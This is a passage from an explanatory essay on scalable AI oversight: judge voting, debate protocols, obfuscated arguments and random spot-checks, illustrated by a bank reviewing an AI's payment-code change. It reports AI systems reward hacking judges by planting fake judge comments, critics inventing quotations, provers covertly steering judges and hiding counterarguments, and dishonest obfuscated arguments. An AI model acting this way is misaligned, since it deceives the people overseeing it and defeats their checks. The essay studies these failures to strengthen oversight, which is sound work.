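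Some false alarms come from a judge's standards rather than carelessness. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes AI checkers that reject valid proofs for leaving out routine steps, or for using an equivalent definition the checker did not expect. Human experts can also disagree about how much an argument may leave unstated, as the mathematicians' disputes over short proofs showed. A tree with hundreds of steps gives them many more chances to disagree.

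The bank could treat an objection as a question for the AI or a second reviewer to answer. Barkallah and colleagues found such a stage essential. In their system, another model checks objections to individual blocks against the original proof. When they removed this check and treated every objection as final, the method did worse than reading the whole proof. Someone who sees more of the argument still has to settle the objections raised by judges of single steps.

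### What more judges can repair

If false alarms are independent, the bank can reduce them by giving each step to three judges and following the majority. If each judge wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, the majority wrongly rejects only 0.12%. A valid 100-step argument then passes 89% of the time, or more than 99% of the time with five judges per step.

Voting can work over very long chains. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small AI model solve a puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs this takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked the model for each move separately, repeating the question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability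 *p* and there is one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins a vote with a lead of *k* with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The system solved the puzzle without an error, using models far weaker than those of late 2026.

The method works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step and errors don't cluster on the same steps. Meyerson and colleagues discarded overlong and badly formatted answers because errors in these tended to cluster. They also gave the model the strategy for the puzzle, so each call only had to carry out a clear instruction. Deciding whether ten lines of code prevent every double payment is much less clearly defined.

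Majority voting can make detection worse when most judges overlook a flaw. If each judge notices a subtle flaw 30% of the time, a majority of three notices it only 22% of the time. The bank could instead reject a step if any judge objects, which would raise the detection rate to 66%. But the three judges would then wrongly reject 6% of good steps, and a valid 100-step argument would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

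*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the stricter rule on competition proofs. Its method checks a whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and rejects the proof at the first error. With the model GPT-5-mini, it caught 84% of flawed proofs, up from about 68% for a single reading, but the share of valid proofs that passed fell from 92% to 86%. Majority voting made almost no difference. The loss of valid proofs may be smaller than it looks, because when Huang and colleagues examined 20 apparent false alarms by the stronger GPT-5, nine were serious errors that the human graders had missed. Only two of the 20 were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 for a smaller model.

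No voting rule can do much about errors that all the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

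9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel could not be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391), however many similar models joined it. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of the sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, so not every departure from the majority was a clear mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that the ten judges on a different panel were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

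Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent as panels of models, but the estimate comes from pooled answers and treats the people as interchangeable. People can also share blind spots. Ten more judges who saw only the subclaims about the film banned in China might well have missed the same gap.

### Steps that people still dispute

So far each step has had a right answer that a judge with enough context could find. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this will often not be true in AI safety research. In their example, a team wants to know how likely a new AI is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden aim. One subtask is to decide how much the team can learn about the new AI from an experiment on a different AI that was built to have a known flaw. Experts may disagree about this even when they have all the relevant facts. But iterated amplification and similar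 proposals assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask.

When a task doesn't split into steps, specialists may still help. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking each expert only to rule out answers within their own field. For example, a settlement lawyer could reject a change that breaks a settlement rule without being able to confirm that the rest of it is safe.

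Bowkis and colleagues' other objection is about combining the judgements. Suppose ten studies of the new AI each produce a reassuring result that would be half as likely if the AI were scheming. A team that started with even odds and treated the studies as independent would put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on one untested assumption about how such systems behave, the last nine may add nothing to the first, and the chance is then one in three. The overall assessment would be badly wrong even if each of the ten judges were right about their own study. The weakest-step rule wouldn't catch the error, because none of the ten steps is bad.

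The team has to find the assumptions that the studies share, and a reviewer who sees only one study can't do that. The team could ask an AI to pick out a few key studies so that there are fewer connections to trace, but the result would then depend on the AI's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI-written research to be more correlated than human research, because the systems that write it share training data and methods.

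They still think decomposition is useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. Nobody yet knows how often this is true in safety research. The more parts there are, the more reliably people need to judge each one. Suppose the engineer, reading whole changes, approves 70% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. Her colleagues judge single steps, wrongly rejecting 3% of good steps and wrongly approving 3% of bad ones. If every argument has ten steps, 74% of the safe changes pass, along with 2% of the unsafe ones that have a single bad step. If every argument has 100 steps, only 5% of the safe changes pass, although each step is as easy to judge as before.

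The bank would also have to pay for all this judging. Dividing the 300,000 steps among reviewers does not reduce the 5,000 hours of work, and having three people judge each step would raise the total to 15,000 hours.

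## Can a second AI point the reviewer to the flawed step?

Most of those 5,000 hours would be spent on sound steps, although one bad step would be enough to reject the change if somebody pointed it out. In a debate, a second AI looks for that step, and the engineer judges the dispute. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdict determining the rewards.

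Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine a debate between two AIs about a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI that wrote the code defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a shared library, saying that the library behaves differently. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs another version. The judge can settle the dispute by checking which version the live system runs, without reading the rest of the change.

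### How little the judge has to read

In a form of debate called cross-examination, one AI, the prover, writes out every step of its reasoning. A second AI, the critic, either accepts the result or names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits the judge has to read. They represent the reasoning as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose the prover claims that the circuit's output is 0 and the critic claims it is 1.

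1. The prover writes down a value for every gate.
2. The critic names one gate. It can choose a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or the final gate if the prover has given that gate the value 1.
3. The judge reads the gate's address. An address of *k* bits can distinguish 2ᵏ gates, so a circuit of a given size needs log₂(size) bits.
4. The judge reads the prover's value for that gate, which is one more bit, and the values of its two inputs, which are two more. The critic wins if the value breaks the gate's rule, or if the final gate has the value 1. Otherwise the prover wins.

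The total is therefore

bits read ≤ log₂(size) + 3

A circuit of 2²⁴ gates, about 17 million, needs at most 24 + 3 = 27 bits, and doubling its size adds only one bit. The original Riemann proof has about as many lines as this circuit has gates, though checking a line of Lean involves far more than checking a gate.

One gate is enough. Suppose the true output is 1 but the prover claims it is 0. If the prover writes 1 for the final gate, it contradicts its own claim, so the critic names that gate and wins. If it writes 0, at least one gate must break its rule, because otherwise every value would be right, from the gates nearest the input through to the last one, which would be 1. The critic can name the faulty gate and win. If the true output is 0 and the prover is honest, every gate obeys its rule and the critic loses whichever one it names.

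No other protocol could let the judge read much less. If she reads *ℓ* bits, and each bit determines where she looks next, there are fewer than 2^*ℓ* places she might look. If the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, she must be able to look at any of them, which requires reading about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that letting her choose places at random, with an error rate of up to one third, lowers this minimum by no more than three bits.

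They also apply cross-examination to the judge's own work. If the judge would need a long calculation to decide who won a debate, the prover can write out that calculation too, and the critic can point to a fault in it. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this method covers every problem that a computer could solve with a feasible amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical amount of time.

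For the payment change, the critic could name one of the 300,000 steps in 19 bits, and the engineer would spend about a minute checking it. But the prover would still have to write out all 300,000. In recursive debate, the prover writes out only the part in dispute. It states its main subclaims, the critic challenges one, the prover splits it into smaller subclaims, and so on. If each claim splits into ten, six rounds are enough to reach any one of a million steps.

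### What the critic and the judge have to get right

The bound of 27 bits assumes that the critic can always find a faulty gate if there is one. A real critic will miss some flaws, and the more it misses, the less its lack of objection shows that a change is safe. Suppose 95 of 100 changes are safe, the critic finds the flaw in 60% of unsafe changes, and the engineer always judges the disputed step correctly. She approves 97 changes, of which two are unsafe. If the critic instead finds the flaw in 95% of unsafe changes, only about one approval in 380 is unsafe.

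The engineer also has to be right about the step that the critic names. With decomposition, a valid argument of 100 steps passed only 13% of the time if judges wrongly rejected 2% of good steps. In a debate she judges only one step, so the same argument would pass 98% of the time if the critic chose that step at random. But training a critic to win rewards it for choosing steps that she will wrongly reject. If her mistakes come from fixed misunderstandings, and the critic has learned what they are, it will choose a step that she misunderstands whenever there is one. A valid 100-step argument contains at least one such step 87% of the time, so the pass rate falls back to 13%.

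In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on this kind of training. They assume that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach people. The developer would also need evidence that neither AI is holding back during training, for example by never trying a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to get that evidence yet.

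A prover can influence the judge on other matters even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a version of cross-examination in which the prover reports probabilities. The prover can shift each report by an amount too small for the critic to challenge successfully, and use the pattern of shifts to tell the judge something unrelated to the question. The amount of information it conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The bank's AI might win every debate about payments honestly, yet choose true statements that leave the engineer with a poor opinion of a rival supplier. Holland and colleagues reduce the effect by checking for small deviations that persist over several rounds, but this makes more work for the judge.

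### A flaw that neither side can find

The critic may be unable to find the flawed step even when it knows that the prover is wrong. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that 8,633 is prime. If the number were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 93. The prover could split this range into intervals and say that there is no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 92. The last statement is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. With such a small number, the critic can find the factor and win.

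If 8,633 were replaced with the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, the randomised test for primes that Easwaran discussed would show almost at once that the number is not prime, but it would not reveal a factor. The prover would again divide the range into intervals, and keep dividing whichever one the critic challenged. Both AIs could establish that one interval contains a factor, but neither could identify which. To choose correctly, the critic would have to factor the number, and a widely used encryption system depends on nobody being able to do that in a reasonable time. If the critic guessed among ten intervals in each of six rounds, its chance of choosing correctly every time would be one in a million.

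An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano (2020) explain in *Debate update* why a judge can't reject every argument that looks like this. When the argument is dishonest, the critic says that there must be an error somewhere but that it doesn't know where. A dishonest critic can say the same about an honest argument that is long and delicate. Any single step the judge examines is certain to be right in the honest argument and almost certain to be right in the dishonest one.

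They do not think the factoring example itself would defeat a debate. The critic could explain to the judge that factors are extremely hard to find, so its failure to find one means little. The problem is more serious when the judge has no such explanation for why the flaw is hard to find.

Pure logic shows how easily a flaw can become hard to find. To defend any claim X, the prover picks an unrelated statement B that nobody can settle, and replaces X with two statements:

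1. If B is true, then X is true.
2. If statement 1 is true, then X is true.

Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. On that reading, the two statements together prove X. Both are true if X is true, but if X is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. Without knowing whether B is true, the critic can't tell which. The prover can then split each statement in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and if X is false, exactly one of them is false.

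A judge would notice something odd about statements like these, but Barnes and Christiano's more important finding is that people can do something similar in ordinary language. They ran debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could pick a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argued for the subclaim, used it to support the answer, and repeated the procedure at lower levels of the argument. Barnes and Christiano thought they could make such an argument indistinguishable from an honest one for every physics question they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. Checking every step seemed to be the only way to find the flaw.

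These worked examples show that people can use the tactic, but not how often it would succeed. The honest arguments also had problems. Two of them already had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. At the steps where the debaters finally disagreed, the largest gap in confidence was between almost 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, and few people can judge a statement about physics that precisely.

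Barnes and Christiano had already fixed several simpler problems with the debate rules. Dishonest debaters had been evasive, so each side had to state definite claims. Debaters had also changed what they meant by a word during a debate. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the AI when it makes a statement and let the opponent ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning has since become convenient. None of these rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments.

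One way to avoid the problem is to give up recursion and make the prover write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For a software change, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this would require documentation that already answers every plausible criticism. This approach works if the argument is short enough for the AI to write, but it may be too long when the AI relies on learned rules of thumb.

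### Making the prover locate the error

In the debates described so far, the critic loses if it can't point to the flaw. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, reverses this burden. The critic becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true. The prover earns more the more this probability agrees with its answer.
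2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the claim than the one it gave before, the prover gains if it named the right direction and loses if it named the wrong one.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim to pursue, and the two AIs repeat the second and third steps on it.
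5. The human judge settles the question at the end of the chain. Her answer takes the place of the estimator's probabilities in deciding the last bet.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits its claim into ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and says that the main claim is false. To earn anything more, the prover has to choose a subclaim and bet on how the 90% is wrong. Imagine that the judge settles that subclaim immediately, and that the prover bets the estimate was too low. If the subclaim is true, the prover gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it is false, the prover loses 0.9. The average result is

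0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that the estimate was too high also gives an average of zero. The prover therefore gains nothing from a flaw it can't locate, and the estimator doesn't have to locate the flaw either.

The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover can't, on average, tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, provided that each claim splits into few subclaims. Their bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could exploit their errors. Nobody could carry out this construction, because each correction requires knowing the true answers, so developers would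 have to hope that ordinary training finds a suitable estimator.

An honest prover can have trouble too. Suppose the main claim requires ten subclaims, all of which are true. The estimator can give each a 90% probability, on the grounds that one of them is probably false. The prover can bet that the estimate for some subclaim is too low, but it gains only 0.1. If the estimator divides its doubt the same way at the next level, its error there is only 0.01. After six levels, the honest prover's advantage is one in a million, and training would need about a million debates to detect it.

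Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because ten separate 10% doubts can add up to certainty that something is wrong. By contrast, if two thirds of published studies find a drug effective, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. Over six levels, lowering ρ from 10 to 4 reduces the number of debates needed from about a million to 4⁶, or about 4,000.

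The protocol may reject a correct argument that is less stable than the rules require, because it can't distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one. Completeness therefore depends on stability, but soundness does not. The prover needs only one stable argument for its claim, but for some claims it may be unable to find one. Mathematical proofs are an obvious worry, since one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might send mathematical subclaims to a proof assistant and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

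The bank's safety argument, as the engineer first received it, is closer to a mathematical proof. The AI might make it more stable by adding overlapping evidence, such as tests of the retry code, a separate filter that blocks duplicate payments, and a nightly comparison with the bank's accounts, so that a small doubt about any one of these would matter less.

The theory has also needed repair, because an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. The error came from defining stability with conditional probabilities, which describe how likely a subclaim is given the answers to others. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim taken alone. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now among the paper's authors, found and fixed the mistake. Buhl and colleagues had based their safety argument on this protocol before it was published, although they listed the absence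 of obfuscated arguments as an assumption.

The corrected theorem shows that a prover earns the highest average reward over many training debates by answering correctly, but it does not guarantee the engineer a right verdict on today's change. The result is useful only if training leads the AIs to the strategies that the theory describes. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the trained systems instead learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information.

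### Do people judge better after a debate?

Early experiments, described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, often gave the debaters a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge could not read. Short debates did not help at first, but later debates beat consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a further gain from training the debaters. When judges could see the same material as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all, which suggests that part of the earlier gain came from debaters quoting text the judge had never seen.

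Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 participants across five conditions about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, rather than hiding a text from them. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights or only supported early research into them. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement. In the basic debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, and chose again.

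Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy condition it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. But the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so more than half of its improvement could have come from people giving up a wrong belief and then guessing. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 people in each condition. The experiment is better evidence that debate can weaken mistaken beliefs than that it reliably leads people to the truth.

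Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards made no difference. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% overall. The bank could ask several engineers to judge a disputed step separately and send it back if few of them are sure.

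Each debate was at most 600 words long, with three turns of up to 100 words per debater. The questions were hard because people lacked the facts, and answering them did not require a long chain of reasoning. The experiment therefore does not test whether debate helps people judge long arguments, and Carro and colleagues warn against extending its results to more complex tasks.

Reading the debates did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for mixed results like these. In that study, stronger models answered programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judged the answers. The judge could see the whole problem, and a critic that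 was free to agree or disagree with the answer explained its view.

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and once it had spoken, judges did much less checking of their own and treated its objection as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds mathematics problems, describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

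The same conditions would be worth testing at the bank. It could plant known faults in old software changes and see whether the critic finds more of them than the engineer does alone. It could also record whether she opens the code the critic mentions or just accepts the objection. If she only decides which AI sounds more convincing, she is skimming again and has a second text to read.

### Training critics that must win

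Apart from the early self-play experiment, the studies so far had AI judges and people read debates between models that had not been trained to debate. Training matters because debaters rewarded for winning will learn to do whatever wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this with mathematics problems whose answers they knew but did not use in the debate training. One model both solved problems and criticised solutions. A weaker model, which stayed fixed throughout, judged whether each solution's final answer was right. The solver received a higher reward the more often the judge accepted its answer, and the critic received the rest.

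For comparison, a solver was trained with the same judge but no critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy first improved and then fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. The solver used authoritative language, declared problems faulty, and inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained these fake comments. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

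With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable for much longer during training. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the known answers. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than accuracy staying near its peak. On tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

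Early in training, the critics often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. They pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply then improved the judge's verdicts. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, and Kenton and colleagues found none with their normal judge either. Replies may help mainly when the judge can't check the critic's claims alone.

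These results also depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Since most solutions were correct, the critic must have won many debates it should have lost. The judge was treating length as a sign of quality, as the students with nothing at stake had done. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, which kept the two sides in balance. They think that without some such restriction, debate training would probably lead debaters to exploit the judge. They also acknowledge that a short critique may leave out the explanation a judge needs to understand a subtle error.

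A critic could explain some flaws in the payment software easily in 150 words. For example, it could list the events that lead to a double payment in a few lines. It would be harder to show the engineer in that space how each of ten pieces of reassuring evidence depends on the same doubtful assumption. If the bank allowed the critic more room, the engineer would have to judge another long argument, written by an AI trained to win.

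## How much does checking a random sample establish?

A reviewer who doesn't want to rely on a critic to find the faulty step can pick some steps herself and check only those. If she picks them at random after the AI has finished writing, the AI can't have taken special care over them. She will miss any flaw outside her sample, but she can calculate how likely that is.

### The arithmetic of sampling

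If a fraction *f* of the steps is wrong, a step picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *k* independent picks are all sound is

P(miss every error) = (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 1% of an argument's steps are wrong, 300 random checks will miss every error about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The formula doesn't depend on the argument's length, so 300 checks work as well on ten million steps as on ten thousand. But random checks work badly when errors are rare. If one step in a million is wrong, 1,000 checks will find an error only about 0.1% of the time. For a 95% chance of checking at least one wrong step, a reviewer needs about 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of steps that are wrong.

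If an argument has exactly one wrong step, a reviewer's chance of finding it in a random sample equals the share of steps she checks, provided she never checks the same step twice. In 20 hours, at one minute per step, the bank's engineer could check 1,200 of the 300,000 steps in the safety argument, which gives her a 0.4% chance. To reach 95%, she would have to check 95% of the steps.

Sampling works much better on a collection of separate items, such as payment records or employees being tested on their understanding of a system. If 300 randomly chosen payment records contain no errors, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the records are wrong. That is useful because a wrong record affects one customer and doesn't change the other records. The same result for the safety argument would still allow almost 3,000 wrong steps, any one of which could make the conclusion false.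 The review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* gives the example of joke proofs that 1 = 2, which hide a single error among otherwise correct lines.

Sampling becomes effective again if a false conclusion requires many errors. Suppose the AI reports that 700 of 1,000 expert judgements favour a claim, and the bank will accept the claim if a majority favour it. If the majority is really against it, at least 200 of the reported judgements must be false. Twenty random checks would miss all of them at most about 1% of the time, since 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012.

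### Spreading an error out

For some calculations, the checker can make one error visible in many places. Multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications by the usual method and gives a grid of a million numbers. If one of those numbers is wrong, recalculating 1,000 of them at random will find it 0.1% of the time. Rusins Freivalds published a much better check in 1977. To test a claim that A × B = C:

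1. Toss a coin for each column to make a random list *t* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by *t*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *t* and compare the two answers.

If the claim is true, the answers always match. For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI gives the last number as 51. There are four possible lists:

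| *t* | A × (B × *t*) | C × *t* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

Half of the lists expose the error here, and at least half always will, however large the matrices are and wherever the errors lie. If a number in C is wrong and every entry of *t* is fixed except the one for that number's column, switching that entry between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two answers, so the difference can't be zero both times.

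Twenty checks with fresh lists therefore miss an error less than once in a million times. For the large matrices, they need at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to redo the work. The AI has to commit to C before it sees the lists, because otherwise it could choose errors that the checks would miss.

### Proofs that a checker can sample

Freivalds' check depends on the structure of matrix multiplication, but a similar check exists for formal proofs in general. In 1992 Arora, Lund and colleagues showed in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems* that an author can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof of a true claim. If the claim is false, the checker rejects any supposed proof of it at least half the time, so ten repetitions let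 a false claim through less than once in 1,000 attempts. This result is called the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem.

A reader of an ordinary proof has to check every step, because one bad inference may be the only error. Moshkovitz explains in *The Tale of the PCP Theorem* that in a probabilistically checkable proof, several statements can each determine the same other statement. If the conclusion is false, almost all of these connections fail, so a checker who tests one at random will probably find a failure.

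The rewriting uses polynomials. For example, three numbers can serve as the heights of a curve at the points 1, 2 and 3. Exactly one curve of the form *ax*² + *bx* + *c* passes through them. The rewritten version lists that curve's height at 101 points, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 101. Two different curves of this form agree at no more than two points, so changing one of the original three numbers changes 99 of the 101 values.

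This encoding makes a change to the proof easy to see, but the checker also needs to know that the proof is valid. In the construction that Moshkovitz outlines, checking validity means checking whether a certain sum, with one term for each position in the proof, equals zero. The proof's author writes out partial sums along with the proof. These are polynomials too, so a false partial sum is wrong almost everywhere. If the proof has a million positions, each labeled with six digits, the checker can test the sum by reading (6 + 1) × (10 + 1) + 2 = 79 values. Repeating the construction reduces the number further, eventually to two statements. The author has to do extra work and write a somewhat longer text.

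Ordinary prose has no such encoding, because the theorem requires a formal system with exact rules for whether each step follows from earlier ones. The bank could turn the letters of its safety argument into a polynomial, so that changing one word would change almost every value. But the encoding would not test whether "the retry code has passed extensive tests" is a good reason to believe that no payment goes out twice, or expose an omission, such as a fifth way of paying twice that the argument never mentions. If the bank could put the whole argument into a formal language, a computer could usually check every step, and nobody would need to sample.

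### When the person checking makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the checker never misreads anything. Zhang and colleagues modelled a person who checks details supplied by an AI and sometimes gets a check wrong. In their main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that each speaker is available and that no two overlapping sessions share a room. She then picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Suppose Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser picks the requirement that these don't overlap, the schedule fails regardless of how the AI answers.

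Let *J* be the number of requirements, *c* the chance that she carries out a check correctly, and *a* the chance that an honest AI supplies what she needs. A bad schedule breaks at least one requirement, so she catches it on any one check with probability at least *c*/*J*. She refuses the schedule at the first failed check. With δ and γ again standing for the error rates she will tolerate, *n* checks are enough if

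- False claims: (1 − *c*/*J*)ⁿ ≤ δ
- True claims: (*a* × *c*)ⁿ ≥ 1 − γ

Each additional check lowers both left-hand sides, so bad schedules are less likely to pass but good ones are more likely to fail. The limit on false acceptance therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejection sets a maximum. If the minimum is larger than the maximum, these formulas can't guarantee both targets for any number of checks.

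The schedule is such a case. Ten sessions give 100 requirements. If the organiser judges each check correctly 90% of the time and wants to accept a bad schedule at most 5% of the time, 332 checks must pass before she accepts one. The guaranteed chance that a good schedule passes them all is below one in a quadrillion. To accept good schedules 80% of the time, she could make no more than about one mistake in 1,300 checks, even if the AI always supplied the right entries. If she picks at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows her suspicions about entries that look odd, the number of passed checks she needs rises to 1,663, because checking odd-looking entries has no guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict. With a list this short, she would do better to go through all 100 requirements once.

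Freivalds' check gives a person much better odds, since each round exposes an error at least half the time instead of one time in 100. Zhang and colleagues compared it with multiplying two 20 × 20 matrices in full, for a reviewer with the same total effort to spend. The targets were to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time. Their assumptions about human reliability lead to these guarantees:

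| Method | Wrong product accepted, at most | Right product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six random checks | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Five is the only number of checks that meets both targets. A full multiplication would settle the question if the reviewer made no mistakes, but under the model she has a 6% chance of making one. With six checks, she has more opportunities to make a mistake and less effort to spend on each check.

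These percentages illustrate the model and don't come from measurements of people. In the paper's simulations, one AI model questioned another, with no human reviewers and without the prescribed random checks. When the answering model was told to defend a wrong answer to a science question, the questioner accepted the answer in 12 of 198 cases. It accepted 18 of 198 when the answering model was also told that it faced a smaller model. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair did worse even without any instruction to deceive. The questioner accepted 32% of wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of right ones.

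Measuring *c* for real reviewers would also be difficult. An average success rate isn't enough, because the guarantee has to hold for whatever the AI sends. A dishonest AI could supply accurate records in a layout that makes people misread them.

### One AI prover and many human judgements

Debate needs a second AI that is able and willing to expose the first. Computer scientists have long had interactive proofs that need only one untrusted prover, but these apply to calculations with fixed rules, which the verifier can turn into polynomials. An AI's task often includes questions that only a person can settle. For example, a contract may be acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every passage. Nobody has a formula for the lawyer's answers, so the verifier can't turn them into polynomials.

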